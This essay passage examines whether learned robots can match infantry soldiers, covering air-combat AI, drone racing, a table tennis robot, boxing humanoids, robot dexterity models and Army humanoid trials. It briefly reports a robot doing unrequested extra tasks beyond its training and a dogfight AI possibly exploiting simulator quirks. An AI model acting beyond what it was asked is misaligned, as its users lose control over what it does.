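Suppose engineers want a humanoid robot to stay on its feet when someone shoves it from the left. The observation is its joint angles and speeds, the tilt of its torso, and how fast it is tipping. The action is a target for every joint. The robot gets one point for each fiftieth of a second it stays upright, and the attempt ends when it falls or after ten seconds.

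With γ at 0.99, a robot that stays up for the full ten seconds scores about 99 after discounting, and one that falls after a second scores about 39. At first the policy's numbers are random and every robot falls, most of them without being shoved. The shoves begin after some training, once the robots can stand.

Suppose attempts now score an average of 60, counting from the moment of the shove. In one simulated robot, a random variation swings the right leg outward, and the foot lands in time to keep the robot upright. It scores 99, which is above average, so the software makes that leg movement more likely whenever the torso is tipping to the right. Another robot stiffens both legs and falls within a second. It scores only 39, so the software makes stiffening less likely. After enough rounds, nearly all the robots step to the side when shoved.

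The engineers then make the practice harder by varying the strength and direction of the shove, adding weight to some robots' backs and making some floors slippery. A long step tends to slide on a slippery floor, so shorter steps score better there. When the motors respond late, the robot has to start moving sooner. The engineers also subtract points for wasted effort, because a robot that earns points only for staying up may learn to flail its arms.

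Physics does supply a rule for where the foot should go. In a simple model, a body whose center of mass is at height h and moving sideways at speed v comes to rest if the foot lands a distance

v√(h/g)

beyond the point directly below the center of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a center of mass 70 centimeters up and moving at one meter per second, that is about 27 centimeters. An engineer could program this rule, and some have built walking robots that way. The learned policy never receives it. If training succeeds, the foot lands in roughly the right place because robots that put it elsewhere fell over. Polanyi's cyclist is in the same position, since he obeys a formula for balance that he may never have seen.

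### Peck's question and the dogfights of 2020

Long before robots could do much of this, the journalist Michael Peck proposed a way to test the skeptics' second step. A program called ALPHA had just shot down a retired Air Force colonel in every one of their simulated air battles, and in The National Interest's *Sorry, R2-D2*, Peck asked, "can a dogfight be reduced to a series of logical propositions?" He wrote that if it could, someone could develop an AI that would beat a human pilot most of the time, but if inspiration, chance and improvisation still decided the outcome, human warriors were far from obsolete.

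A contest in August 2020 provided an answer that Peck had not allowed for. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight teams to build software that could fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a one-on-one fight at close range. Each aircraft had only a gun, which did damage if the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

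(3,000 − d)/2,500

so a shot from 500 feet did five times as much as one from 2,500. A fight lasted at most 300 seconds, and a pilot who went below 1,000 feet lost.

The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then won 5–0 against a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. He had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Pope and colleagues report that their policy, which finished second in the tournament, also beat a graduate of that course 5–0.

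Nobody had reduced dogfighting to a set of rules, though the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which ran the contest, had built one practice opponent that followed a script written by people. If an enemy closed in from behind, for example, it could brake hard so that the enemy flew past. The laboratory's best practice opponent learned by fighting earlier versions of itself, with no human input. DeMay and colleagues equate the scripted program with a novice pilot and the self-taught one with an expert.

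Peck had assumed that a machine could fight well only if people first put the fight into logical form, but learning made that step unnecessary. He also suspected that a simulation might not let a human pilot try everything he could in a real war, and that doubt has held up better.

The 2020 contest gave good grounds for this suspicion. Both sides knew exactly where the other aircraft was, without radar or visual errors. Real pilots in training may not pass within 500 feet of each other, and Banger had absorbed that rule, while the software made aggressive head-on attacks. He survived longer in each successive round as he tried to learn its methods. According to *AI Versus Ace*, the contest rules did not allow the software to learn from him. The Next Web (2020) quoted Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the program for DARPA, as saying that simulation is "doomed to succeed". He thought the software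 might have been exploiting some oddity of the simulator. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), he confined the result to "this limited environment".

AI has since flown real fighters, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that it now routinely flies mock dogfights within visual range. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes tests in which an AI pilot intercepted a crewed jet 27 times over eight flights, using an infrared sensor on its own aircraft instead of perfect data. These flights answer part of the objection about information. But an intercept only brings an aircraft into position against its target, so the tests had no winner, and New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that a safety pilot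 was on board. DARPA (2026) still sees hard questions about how combat AI will perform in the "extreme fog and friction" of war.

### Drones against champion pilots

Drone racing moved the contest from the simulator to a physical track. Pilots steer small drones through a series of gates, watching the view from the drone's camera, and the fastest wins. A system called Swift first beat champion pilots head to head on an indoor track in 2022, and its designers published the result in 2023. Swift won several heats and set the fastest time, but its designers had helped it by using a motion-capture system, which measures positions with outside cameras, to train it to correct its own estimates.

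The organizers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 ruled out such help. Each autonomous drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and had to fly two laps through 11 gates with 1.5-meter-wide openings in a hall 100 meters long. A drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in successive knockout rounds. It finished its quarterfinal in 17.18 seconds and its semifinal in 16.59. Its semifinal opponent's best recorded time, set in another heat, was 19.71. The organizers' results list no times for the three pilots in the heats they lost to it, or for either drone in the final, so the margins are unknown.

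The winning policy has only three layers of 64 units and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. The designers trained it by rewarding progress along the course and penalizing crashes. They trained several versions, and the faster ones were generally less reliable. The winning policy also needed a map of the gates. In a separate race with four drones flying at once, the Delft drone came third because it had no way of avoiding the others.

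People have won since then. *On Your Own* (2025), from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, reports a test in which the human pilot's best time was 5.04 seconds and the drone's was 5.60. In January 2026, the institute's team met the world champion MinChan Kim in a best-of-nine final. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that Kim won 5–4 after the drone hit a gate in the last race.

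Kim often let the drone go ahead and flew cleanly behind it, according to Khaleej Times. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that Kim could recover after a collision but her drone could not, and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from another drone could disrupt its sensors. One lost race out of nine is a narrow margin and does not show that people are generally better, but the champion did win through patience and recovery against a machine that could fly faster laps. A soldier who survived the first minute of a fight might hope to do the same, if the machine made mistakes before he did.

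### A table tennis robot against professionals

A table tennis robot has to respond to its opponent far more than a racing drone does. Sony's AI division built the best one, Ace, an eight-jointed arm that moves about its end of the table and tracks the ball with nine cameras around the court. Its project leader, Peter Dürr, accepts the skeptics' second step but not their conclusion. He said in the Los Angeles Times article *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026) that there is "no way to program a robot by hand" to play the game, and that it has to learn from experience.

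In April 2025, Sony's table tennis robot Ace played under official rules with licensed umpires. Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports that Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had at least ten years' experience, and lost both matches against professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports that it won seven of 13 games against the elite players but only one of seven against the professionals. By December, Ace had beaten a professional.

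Between February and April 2026 it faced eight professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives these results:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Ace's win rate | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
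| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |

Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic team silver medals, thought Ace could rank among the world's top ten women but only about 50th among the men. She said a man with a better serve or more power might break through its defense. The results fit that view, although Ace played few matches against each person.

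Nearly all the players were facing Ace for the first time. Dürr conceded in Futurism's *New AI-Powered Robot Can Destroy Human Champions at Ping Pong* that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) suggests that Ace could beat the top-ranked man with more training, unless such players adapt too well. Shiomi is the only player in the table who faced Ace again, three weeks after her first matches. She won a quarter of her matches the first time and none the second. Her matches are too few to show whether players would do better with more experience against Ace, but her results don't support the skeptics.

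People also lost some of their usual advantages against Ace. Hirano said that she could guess what a human opponent was expecting and tell when they were discouraged; she had no such cues with Ace. A soldier who relies on a lifetime of reading faces would have the same trouble with a robot.

Sony improved Ace mostly by retraining it. The engineers enlarged its network and added a reward for moving early to where the ball would be. They also added shots from its earlier matches, including some by professionals, to the training. They needed real games against increasingly strong players because a simulator cannot reproduce the habits of players nobody has observed.

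Humanoids are well behind Ace. The humanoid in *HITTER* (2025) could keep up a rally, but it needed a person to serve for it, and the paper left skilled opponents to future work. In August 2026 a humanoid rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in an unscored exhibition. The humanoids at that event depended on ten cameras around the table (Global Times, *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning*, 2026), which a robot fighting in an unfamiliar building would not have.

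### Robots that box

Boxing is closer to what the skeptics have in mind, because the opponent is trying to knock the robot down. Much of the 2025 research on humanoid movement involved no opponent. Yin and colleagues cite several systems from that year that taught a robot to follow recorded human motion, which is how a humanoid can perform a martial arts routine.

Yin and colleagues added an opponent to the training. A humanoid that tries to learn boxing by moving its 29 joints at random falls over before it learns anything useful. They therefore compressed the boxers' recorded movements into a set of 32 numbers, so that almost any choice of numbers produces a movement the robot can perform without falling. A second policy then learned which numbers to choose. It first practiced hitting an opponent that stood still, then fought other policies that were learning at the same time. Each policy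 trained against a mixture of its opponent's past and present styles so that it could still beat the old ones.

A fight ended when any part of a robot other than its feet touched the ground. Over tens of thousands of simulated fights, the finished policy won 76% of the time against a policy that had trained only against the latest version of its opponent. It won 95% of the time against a policy that had practiced only on a motionless target. That policy had learned to punch but had never faced an opponent that moved or hit back. The choice of training opponents therefore matters a great deal, and an army would have to ask which enemies its robots had practiced against.

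These opponents were simulated. Yin and colleagues then put two real G1 robots in a room where cameras tracked markers on their hips, and the robots exchanged blows without collapsing. They report no score for the real fights, and no person took part. In the simulation, a punch counted as a hit if its force exceeded 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. The work is good evidence that a humanoid can learn to stay standing while another robot hits it, but it doesn't show that the robot could hurt a person.

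McAllen (2026) reports in *Robots just held their own (very chaotic) athletic games* that robots kickboxed other robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. She says that some of the running events were fully autonomous but does not say whether the kickboxers were. Tangermann's growing confidence that humanoids would beat people with fists and feet may be right, but neither the boxing research nor the Beijing games tested it.

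### What the contests had and war lacks

All these contests had a goal that software could score. The dogfighter had to do damage, the racer had to finish quickly, the table tennis player had to win points and the boxer had to stay on its feet. A squad clearing a house has to take it without killing the residents, while saving ammunition and keeping a way out. Colonel Fetterman's goal changed when he heard women and children behind a courtyard wall. Engineers could write a scoring rule for a simulated house, but they would have to decide in advance how much weight to give each goal, and training would build their mistakes into the policy.

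The machines also had practically unlimited practice at the contests they would later enter. One of the Delft drone's designers says in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that it learned from "millions of tries". Robots can practice some military skills this way too. The physics of a rubble-covered stairwell are the same whoever holds the building, so a robot can practice climbing it, and staying upright after a shove, as often as its makers like. The enemy is harder to simulate. Sony could invite stronger players to Tokyo and retrain Ace on their shots, but an army learns its enemy's methods by fighting, and the enemy may change them before the retraining is done. Military robots would therefore regularly face distribution shift, meaning conditions that differ from those they trained on. Soldiers also lack practice in real combat, but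 they bring a lifetime of experience from outside it.

Fixed rules helped the machines, because nobody could jam the drone's camera or throw a net over the table tennis robot. But some of the rules protected the people. The Los Angeles Times quotes Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, as saying that it would be very easy to build a superhuman table tennis robot that sucked in the ball and shot it back too fast for any human to return. Sony kept Ace's speed and reach comparable to those of a skilled athlete so that it would have to win by playing well, but an army would have no reason to limit its robots this way.

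## How good are robots' hands?

The machines in these contests hardly needed hands. A racing drone has none, Sony's table tennis robot has a paddle for a hand, and a boxing robot needs only fists. A soldier uses his hands for almost everything he does, including reloading, opening doors, digging and bandaging wounds. If robots could learn to balance and punch but never to handle objects, a good part of the skeptics' argument would still hold.

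### Why handling is harder than walking

A walking robot touches its surroundings mostly with the soles of its feet. Its designers know how much it weighs, the ground is usually firm, and a step that lands a centimeter off seldom matters. Still, Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that could walk on almost any surface until it tripped on a very high-friction carpet, after which its makers bought a lot of carpets.

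Picking something up involves an object whose weight, stiffness and slipperiness may all be unknown. To hold an object of mass m between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

mg/(2μ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the surfaces grip each other. If μ is 0.5, a half-kilogram rifle magazine needs about 5 newtons from each finger. If mud lowers μ to 0.2, it needs about 12. A camera can't measure μ, and squeezing everything as hard as possible is no solution, because some things break.

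Fingers also block the view of what they are doing. When a soldier pushes a magazine into a rifle, he feels it catch inside, where no camera can see. Soft materials add another difficulty. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that a wooden block can only lie on one of six sides, while a towel can bunch up in countless ways.

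Simulated practice, which taught humanoids to box, works less well for hands. Ken Goldberg (2025) explains in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that it is good enough for flying, walking and even backflips but notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on microscopic roughness and on tiny changes of shape where two things touch, which engineers can hardly measure, let alone model. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water, so a simulation that looks realistic can still teach the wrong grip.

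### What fingertips feel

The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks takes these figures from a review of work by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson. Some receptors respond to gentle pressure, others to the faint vibration of an object that is starting to slip, and others to stretching of the skin. Sensors in the muscles and tendons add information about force.

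Johansson's laboratory filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. When she tried again with her fingertips anesthetized, she failed several times to get a match out of the box, could not pick up one that had fallen on the table, and fumbled with the match she finally got hold of. She eventually lit it, but it took her four times as long.

Robots get much less information from their hands than people do. Most still use a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and that no laboratory had built the level of touch sensing that a task like lighting a match seems to need. Robot hands have since become better at moving. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) ("Google's robots do more than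 200 tasks") reports that the humanoid Apollo 2 has a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. That is nearly as many as a human hand has. But this range of movement is of limited use if the robot can't feel what it is holding.

### Brooks's objection

Brooks concluded that the humanoids of 2025 would not learn dexterity, however much money investors spent on training them. His companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the PackBot, which Colonel Fetterman used to see inside buildings in Afghanistan, so he is not opposed to robots in general. But he now sells wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial reason to doubt humanoids.

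Many engineers expect robots to learn to use their hands from huge amounts of data, as networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text. Brooks replies that in each of those cases people first put the data into a suitable form, using knowledge of human hearing, sight or language. For speech systems, for example, engineers usually split the microphone signal into bands of frequencies, with techniques that telephone companies developed to preserve what a listener needs. Touch has no comparable techniques, because nobody has worked out how to record it, send it and play it back. Brooks thinks that Figure and Tesla, two makers of humanoids, were collecting the wrong data when they planned to train their robots largely on video of people using their hands.

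He also doubted that a policy, which reacts only to the current readings, is the right thing to learn. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

Brooks expected that it would be more than ten years before anyone could profitably deploy humanoids with even minimal dexterity. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had told journalists that it was a "few-years-away problem", as Scientific American reported.

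The match experiment is Brooks's most vivid evidence, but it supports his argument less clearly than he suggests. The woman lost the feeling in her fingertips and still lit the match, making up for the missing touch with sight, patience and repeated attempts. She was much better off than a robot with no sense of touch, because she had learned the skill with normal fingers and could still feel with the rest of her hand. But engineers can test how far a robot can compensate in the same way.

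### From a picture to a movement

One of the best-documented tests is of π0.7, a robot foundation model that the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. A robot foundation model is a single large network that engineers train on many tasks and many robots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works.

The robot has a camera facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the back. The network receives their current images, up to six earlier images from each, and the positions of the robot's joints. It also receives an instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", and a smaller step within it, such as "open the fridge door". Either a person or a second network can choose the smaller step. A third network can add a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which might show where the gripper should grasp the door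 handle.

The larger part of the model, with four billion adjustable numbers, had already learned from images and text before its robot training began. It relates the instruction to what the cameras show. A smaller part, with 860 million, produces the movement. It starts with random values for the next 50 commands and corrects them in five rounds until they form a smooth motion. In the notation used for simpler policies,

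(a₁, a₂, …, a₅₀) = π(o, c)

where o is what the robot observes and c is the instruction with any additions. Most of the robots carry out 50 commands a second, so the whole sequence covers one second. The robot performs only the first 15 or 25 commands before the network plans again from new images. If a cup slips and the cameras can see it, the correction begins within about half a second.

π0.7 learned largely by imitation, from recordings of people steering robots. The training also included clumsy and failed attempts, many of them by earlier models. Copying those blindly would have taught the robot to fail. Ai and colleagues therefore labeled the recordings with their speed, their quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and the places where something went wrong. When the robot works, its prompt asks for quality 5 and no mistakes.

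This partly answers Brooks's complaint about policies, because the model has a memory of several seconds and works through a plan of smaller steps. It doesn't address touch, since the robots had two-finger grippers and the model's inputs were images and joint positions.

### What π0.7 could and could not do

Even so, π0.7 made espresso, folded boxes, replaced a trash bag and peeled cucumbers. Holson had said that robots succeeded earlier at folding laundry because it needs little force, only a simple pinch, and a precision of one to three centimeters. Peeling a cucumber takes more. A robot without touch can still press, because a joint blocked short of its target keeps pushing, and its joint readings show that something is in the way. This crude sense of force is apparently enough for some jobs.

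π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had practiced. The rate fell to between 60% and 80% on new tasks, or on practiced tasks with a different robot.

In the most impressive of the new tests, Ai and colleagues had the model fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. It had learned to fold on small, light arms and had no recordings of the large ones folding laundry. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had each spent hundreds of hours steering robots but were new to these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time at the same task. The model also changed its technique to suit the large arms. People operating the small arms had usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but with the large arms the model gripped straight down, which worked better.

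The model competed against people operating a robot, so the result doesn't show that it can fold as well as a person can by hand. The result is relevant to comparing remote-controlled and autonomous machines, because replacing the operator with software barely reduced performance at this task.

π0.7 also followed instructions that went against its training. In the training recordings, robots clearing a table always put the trash in the bin and the dishes in a tub. When told to do the reverse, earlier models tended to put things in the usual places, while π0.7 was much better at following the instruction.

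The robot failed at long tasks that were new to it. When told to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time with guidance, according to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) ("Startup creates robot able to perform tasks without prior programming"). A person guided it by giving an instruction for each step, such as "pick up the sweet potato". Ai and colleagues then trained a second network on those instructions, and with that network the robot did about as well without the person.

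It is unclear how new the air fryer task was. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. Ai and colleagues accept that with so much data they cannot be certain which tasks are new, but they argue that generalization consists of recombining familiar pieces. That may be a fair reply in a comparison with a soldier, since much of what he does in an emergency also recombines things he has practiced. But the figure of 60% to 80% for such tasks is a poor guide to how the model would handle something truly unfamiliar.

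### The data gap

Goldberg, who teaches at Berkeley, thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large model. In August 2025, the largest robot dataset he knew of, which paired video with motor commands, covered about one year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

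He expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually and did not mean this as a forecast. He was asking how to get the data sooner. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images. He would rather put robots to work on narrow jobs, using conventional engineering where learning is still unreliable, and save the data they produce. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, had gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years from machines that sort packages.

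The company Generalist tried another approach. It gave people cheap devices to wear while they worked with their hands, and recorded more than 500,000 hours of activity. That is about 57 years, dozens of times more than the collection Goldberg had in mind but less than a thousandth of his 100,000 years. If the collection doubled every year, it would reach that size in about eleven years. But nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, and the results so far suggest that it needs far less for simple jobs.

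Generalist trained its model GEN-1, also released in April 2026, on these recordings without any data from robots. It then added about one hour of robot data for each task. The company compared the result with its own previous model, GEN-0, and with a network that had learned only the task itself:

| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
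| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

So the 64% that Generalist gives for previous models is the average of one earlier model on three tasks. GEN-1 was also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for the older models. The first column is the best evidence for the value of recording people, because a network that had never learned from human activity mostly failed with the same robots and tasks. Generalist says it did not reach 99% on some of the other tasks it tried.

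Other companies are trying to make the recordings fit the robot better. Genesis AI (2026) has built a robot hand modelled on a human hand, and a matching glove that records what the wearer's hand does. In the company's publicity video, the robot hand cracks an egg and solves a Rubik's Cube. The video shows that the robot succeeded once, but doesn't show how often it fails.

### A banana and a dustpan

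Generalist claims that GEN-1 can improvise, meaning that the robot finds its own way to reach a goal when something unexpected happens. In one test, GEN-1 was sorting car parts when a washer got knocked askew in its gripper. Sometimes the robot put the washer down and picked it up again. Other times it pushed the washer partway into its slot to hold it steady while getting a better grip, or brought in its other hand. Generalist says these responses were well outside the training data.

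Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes the company's next model. Engineers used five minutes of recordings to show the robot how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. When they replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, although none of the recordings showed that. The company searched almost 1.9 million scenes in its training data and found nothing very similar.

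This is improvisation in the skeptics' sense, though on a very small scale, with a block, a bowl and plenty of time. After seeing each task once, for a few seconds, the same model averaged 59% success on ten simple new tasks. With five minutes of recordings and a little extra training, it reached 83%, which is still worse than a recruit would do at opening a jar after being shown once.

Davis complained that a robot cannot use initiative outside its programming. Generalist also worries about robots doing more than they were taught. A robot that had learned only to put one block in a bowl sometimes went on to sort all the blocks by color. The company warns that such behavior can be a liability, since users also care about what a robot should not do. Unrequested tidying is harmless in a kitchen but might be harmful near a loaded weapon.

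### The tests of late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which bears directly on Brooks's objection. Apollo 2 humanoids using it worked on active production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. They took loose parts from bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96% of the time. This makes ten more years of waiting look unlikely, but it does not refute Brooks's forecast, because he was writing about profitable use and a trial does not show that the robots are profitable.

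It also supports Brooks's view that touch matters. Infobae reports that part of the training came from 5,000 hours of recorded handling with touch data, which let robots share what one of them had learned. That is only about seven months of continuous handling, but engineers have begun to record and reuse touch data, which Brooks said people had no tradition of doing.

Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that getting rid of the last 4% of failures would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on remote servers, which delays its responses. Physical Intelligence offers its newest models to other companies through remote servers too, according to its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Unlike a factory, a squad under radio jamming cannot rely on its network connection.

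The companies ran all these tests themselves. Independent tests cover somewhat different systems. On November 25 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published results for nine general-purpose AI models that wrote code to control a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands, while separate software kept the robot balanced. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that all nine got full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they racked five dishes in total. They managed to lift boxes only by pressing them between the robot's palms. In a separate test, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once, although they had been told it was fragile.

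These failures fit the view that hands are harder than legs. But the models were not specialized for movement, and Goldberg's warning about simulated contact applies here too. A test on real robot arms suggests that the software between the model and the robot causes some of the trouble. Laurente-Ticong reports that the best of the nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts. With better control software and no change to the model, it succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, which is still slow for this task.

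RoboDojo, a test by researchers at several universities, shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of tasks. The earlier GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first on its 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models made for robots. Understanding Robots found that it got there by excelling at tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled to insert tubes into a rack, a task the specialized models did better.

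### How often is often enough?

A success rate of 99% sounds close to perfect, but many jobs consist of a chain of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n succeed is

pⁿ

| Success per step | All of 20 steps | All of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 96% | 44% | 2% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A robot can fail no more than about once in a thousand steps if it has to complete 100 steps in a row nine times out of ten.

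The formula underestimates how often a robot succeeds if it can try again. Suppose it notices every failure and gets one more attempt at each step, with the same 99% chance. A step then fails for good only once in 10,000 times, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%. The washer therefore matters more than it seems to, because recovering from a fumble helps more in a long task than a slightly better first attempt. Companies' published figures also usually describe a whole job, such as folding a box, which already includes several steps and some recoveries.

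In another way, the formula overestimates the robot's chance of success, because it assumes that failures are independent. If mud covers the camera, the second attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

Measured success rates are uncertain, especially when they come from few attempts. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a robot that succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts might have a true success rate anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. Longer runs are stronger evidence. GEN-1 packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without human help. If every attempt succeeded, its true success rate at that task must be well above 99%, because a robot that failed once in a hundred times would have practically no chance of such a run. A machine can therefore become extremely reliable at a narrow task in a tidy place.

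### A jammed rifle and a tourniquet

A soldier whose rifle fails to fire usually first strikes the bottom of the magazine, pulls back the charging handle, releases it and tries again. A robot that succeeded at each of these four steps 99% of the time would complete all four about 96% of the time. The procedure is reasonably comparable to packing a phone into its case, since both involve fitting one rigid object into another. If two cartridges are wedged in the chamber, the soldier has to lock the bolt back, remove the magazine and work the cartridges loose, often by feel. This resembles the tasks that robots do worst, in which the important contact is out of sight.

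Applying a tourniquet combines nearly all the difficulties. Someone has to pass a soft strap around a limb above the wound, pull it tight, twist a rod until the bleeding stops and hook the rod into a clip. Apollo 2 can tie a ribbon into a bow, which is an achievement with soft material, but a ribbon on a gift box lies still and a loose bow does no harm. A wounded man may thrash, blood makes the strap slippery, and the right tension depends on his body. He may also bleed to death within minutes, which limits how many times the robot can retry.

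None of the tasks that Physical Intelligence and Generalist describe in presenting these models involves a weapon, a wound, mud or darkness. The reported success rates come from tasks in kitchens, in bedrooms and at worktables, and we can't reliably use them to estimate a success rate in a trench at night. Darkness alone might favor the robot, which could carry an infrared camera. Mud would hinder the robot more than the soldier, because a model like π0.7 gets information about the object in its gripper almost entirely from its cameras, while a soldier who can't see can still find the charging handle by touch.

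The soldier has this advantage only while his fingers work. Cold numbs them and gloves cover them. A soldier with numb hands is much like the woman with the anesthetized fingertips. He will probably clear the jam, but slowly and after several attempts.

At present, a soldier is clearly better with his hands than any robot these companies have described. How much that helps him in a fight depends on what the robot has to handle. A tracked vehicle with a machine gun needs hands only when the gun jams or runs out of ammunition. The first jobs Fedorov has in mind for humanoids, such as loading a machine gun or changing a battery, are closer to arranging car parts than to treating a casualty.

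An army could also change its equipment to suit the robot, for example by giving ammunition boxes handles made for a gripper. Warehouses have already done something similar. Brooks notes that the soft packages used for online orders have developed together with the suction cups that lift them, so a robot with no fingers can pick them up.

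## Can a humanoid robot do an infantry soldier's physical work?

Lieutenant Colonel Irwin-Clark reckoned that most of an infantryman's job is being fit and strong, surviving in the field and digging holes. Much of that takes stamina more than dexterity, so a humanoid with clumsy hands might still manage it. Two events in 2026, about two weeks apart, tested humanoids on parts of this work and left very different impressions.

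### A sprint and a bucket of soil

The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing drew 2,056 robots in August. Tiangong Ultra won the 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The 2025 winner took 21.50 seconds. According to Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026), all five finalists beat Bolt's time, and the winning time over 1,500 meters fell from 6 minutes 34 seconds to 2 minutes 22 seconds. The engineers had strengthened Tiangong Ultra's joints, lightened its frame and given it a map of the track, so it no longer had to follow the lane lines.

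The record-breaking robots also lacked parts that a sprinter doesn't need. Scott Walter, who assesses robotics companies for an investment fund, says in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) that they had no wrists or hands, so they could not hold a baton to run a relay. He said that specialization is easy but general purpose is not. The robots could accelerate only in a straight line and could not stop without crashing. BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026) describes them hitting a padded wall at full speed and needing help afterwards. Other robots at the Games fell over, and some caught fire.

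The times are still strong evidence that motors and balance software can outdo human legs at running, and they disprove the view that no machine could run like a person. But a soldier also has to carry a load and stop at a doorway, and the times don't measure either ability.

The US Army's xTechHumanoid contest was closer to a soldier's daily work. The Army wanted prototypes that could work alongside troops and offered up to $490,000 in prizes (Hepburn, 2025, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*). It received 103 proposals and chose ten finalists. Nine of them showed their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on September 9 and 10, and the Army named five winners the next day (Kent, *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech*). Four of the five won with components: a battery system, a portable generator,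 touch sensors for fingertips, and software that turns a commander's intent into actions for a robot.

The only complete humanoid among the winners was Alex, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). Local Pulse's *Meet Alex IHMC's next generation humanoid robot* (2025) reports that the US Navy's research office funded Alex and that its designers built it for work outside the laboratory. In a video described by Military Times, Alex crossed a field by following voice commands, then a person with a remote control steered it through woods and over gravel. It gripped a small shovel and started to dig, but failed to pour the soil into a bucket. Finally it collapsed, and people took it away on a gurney.

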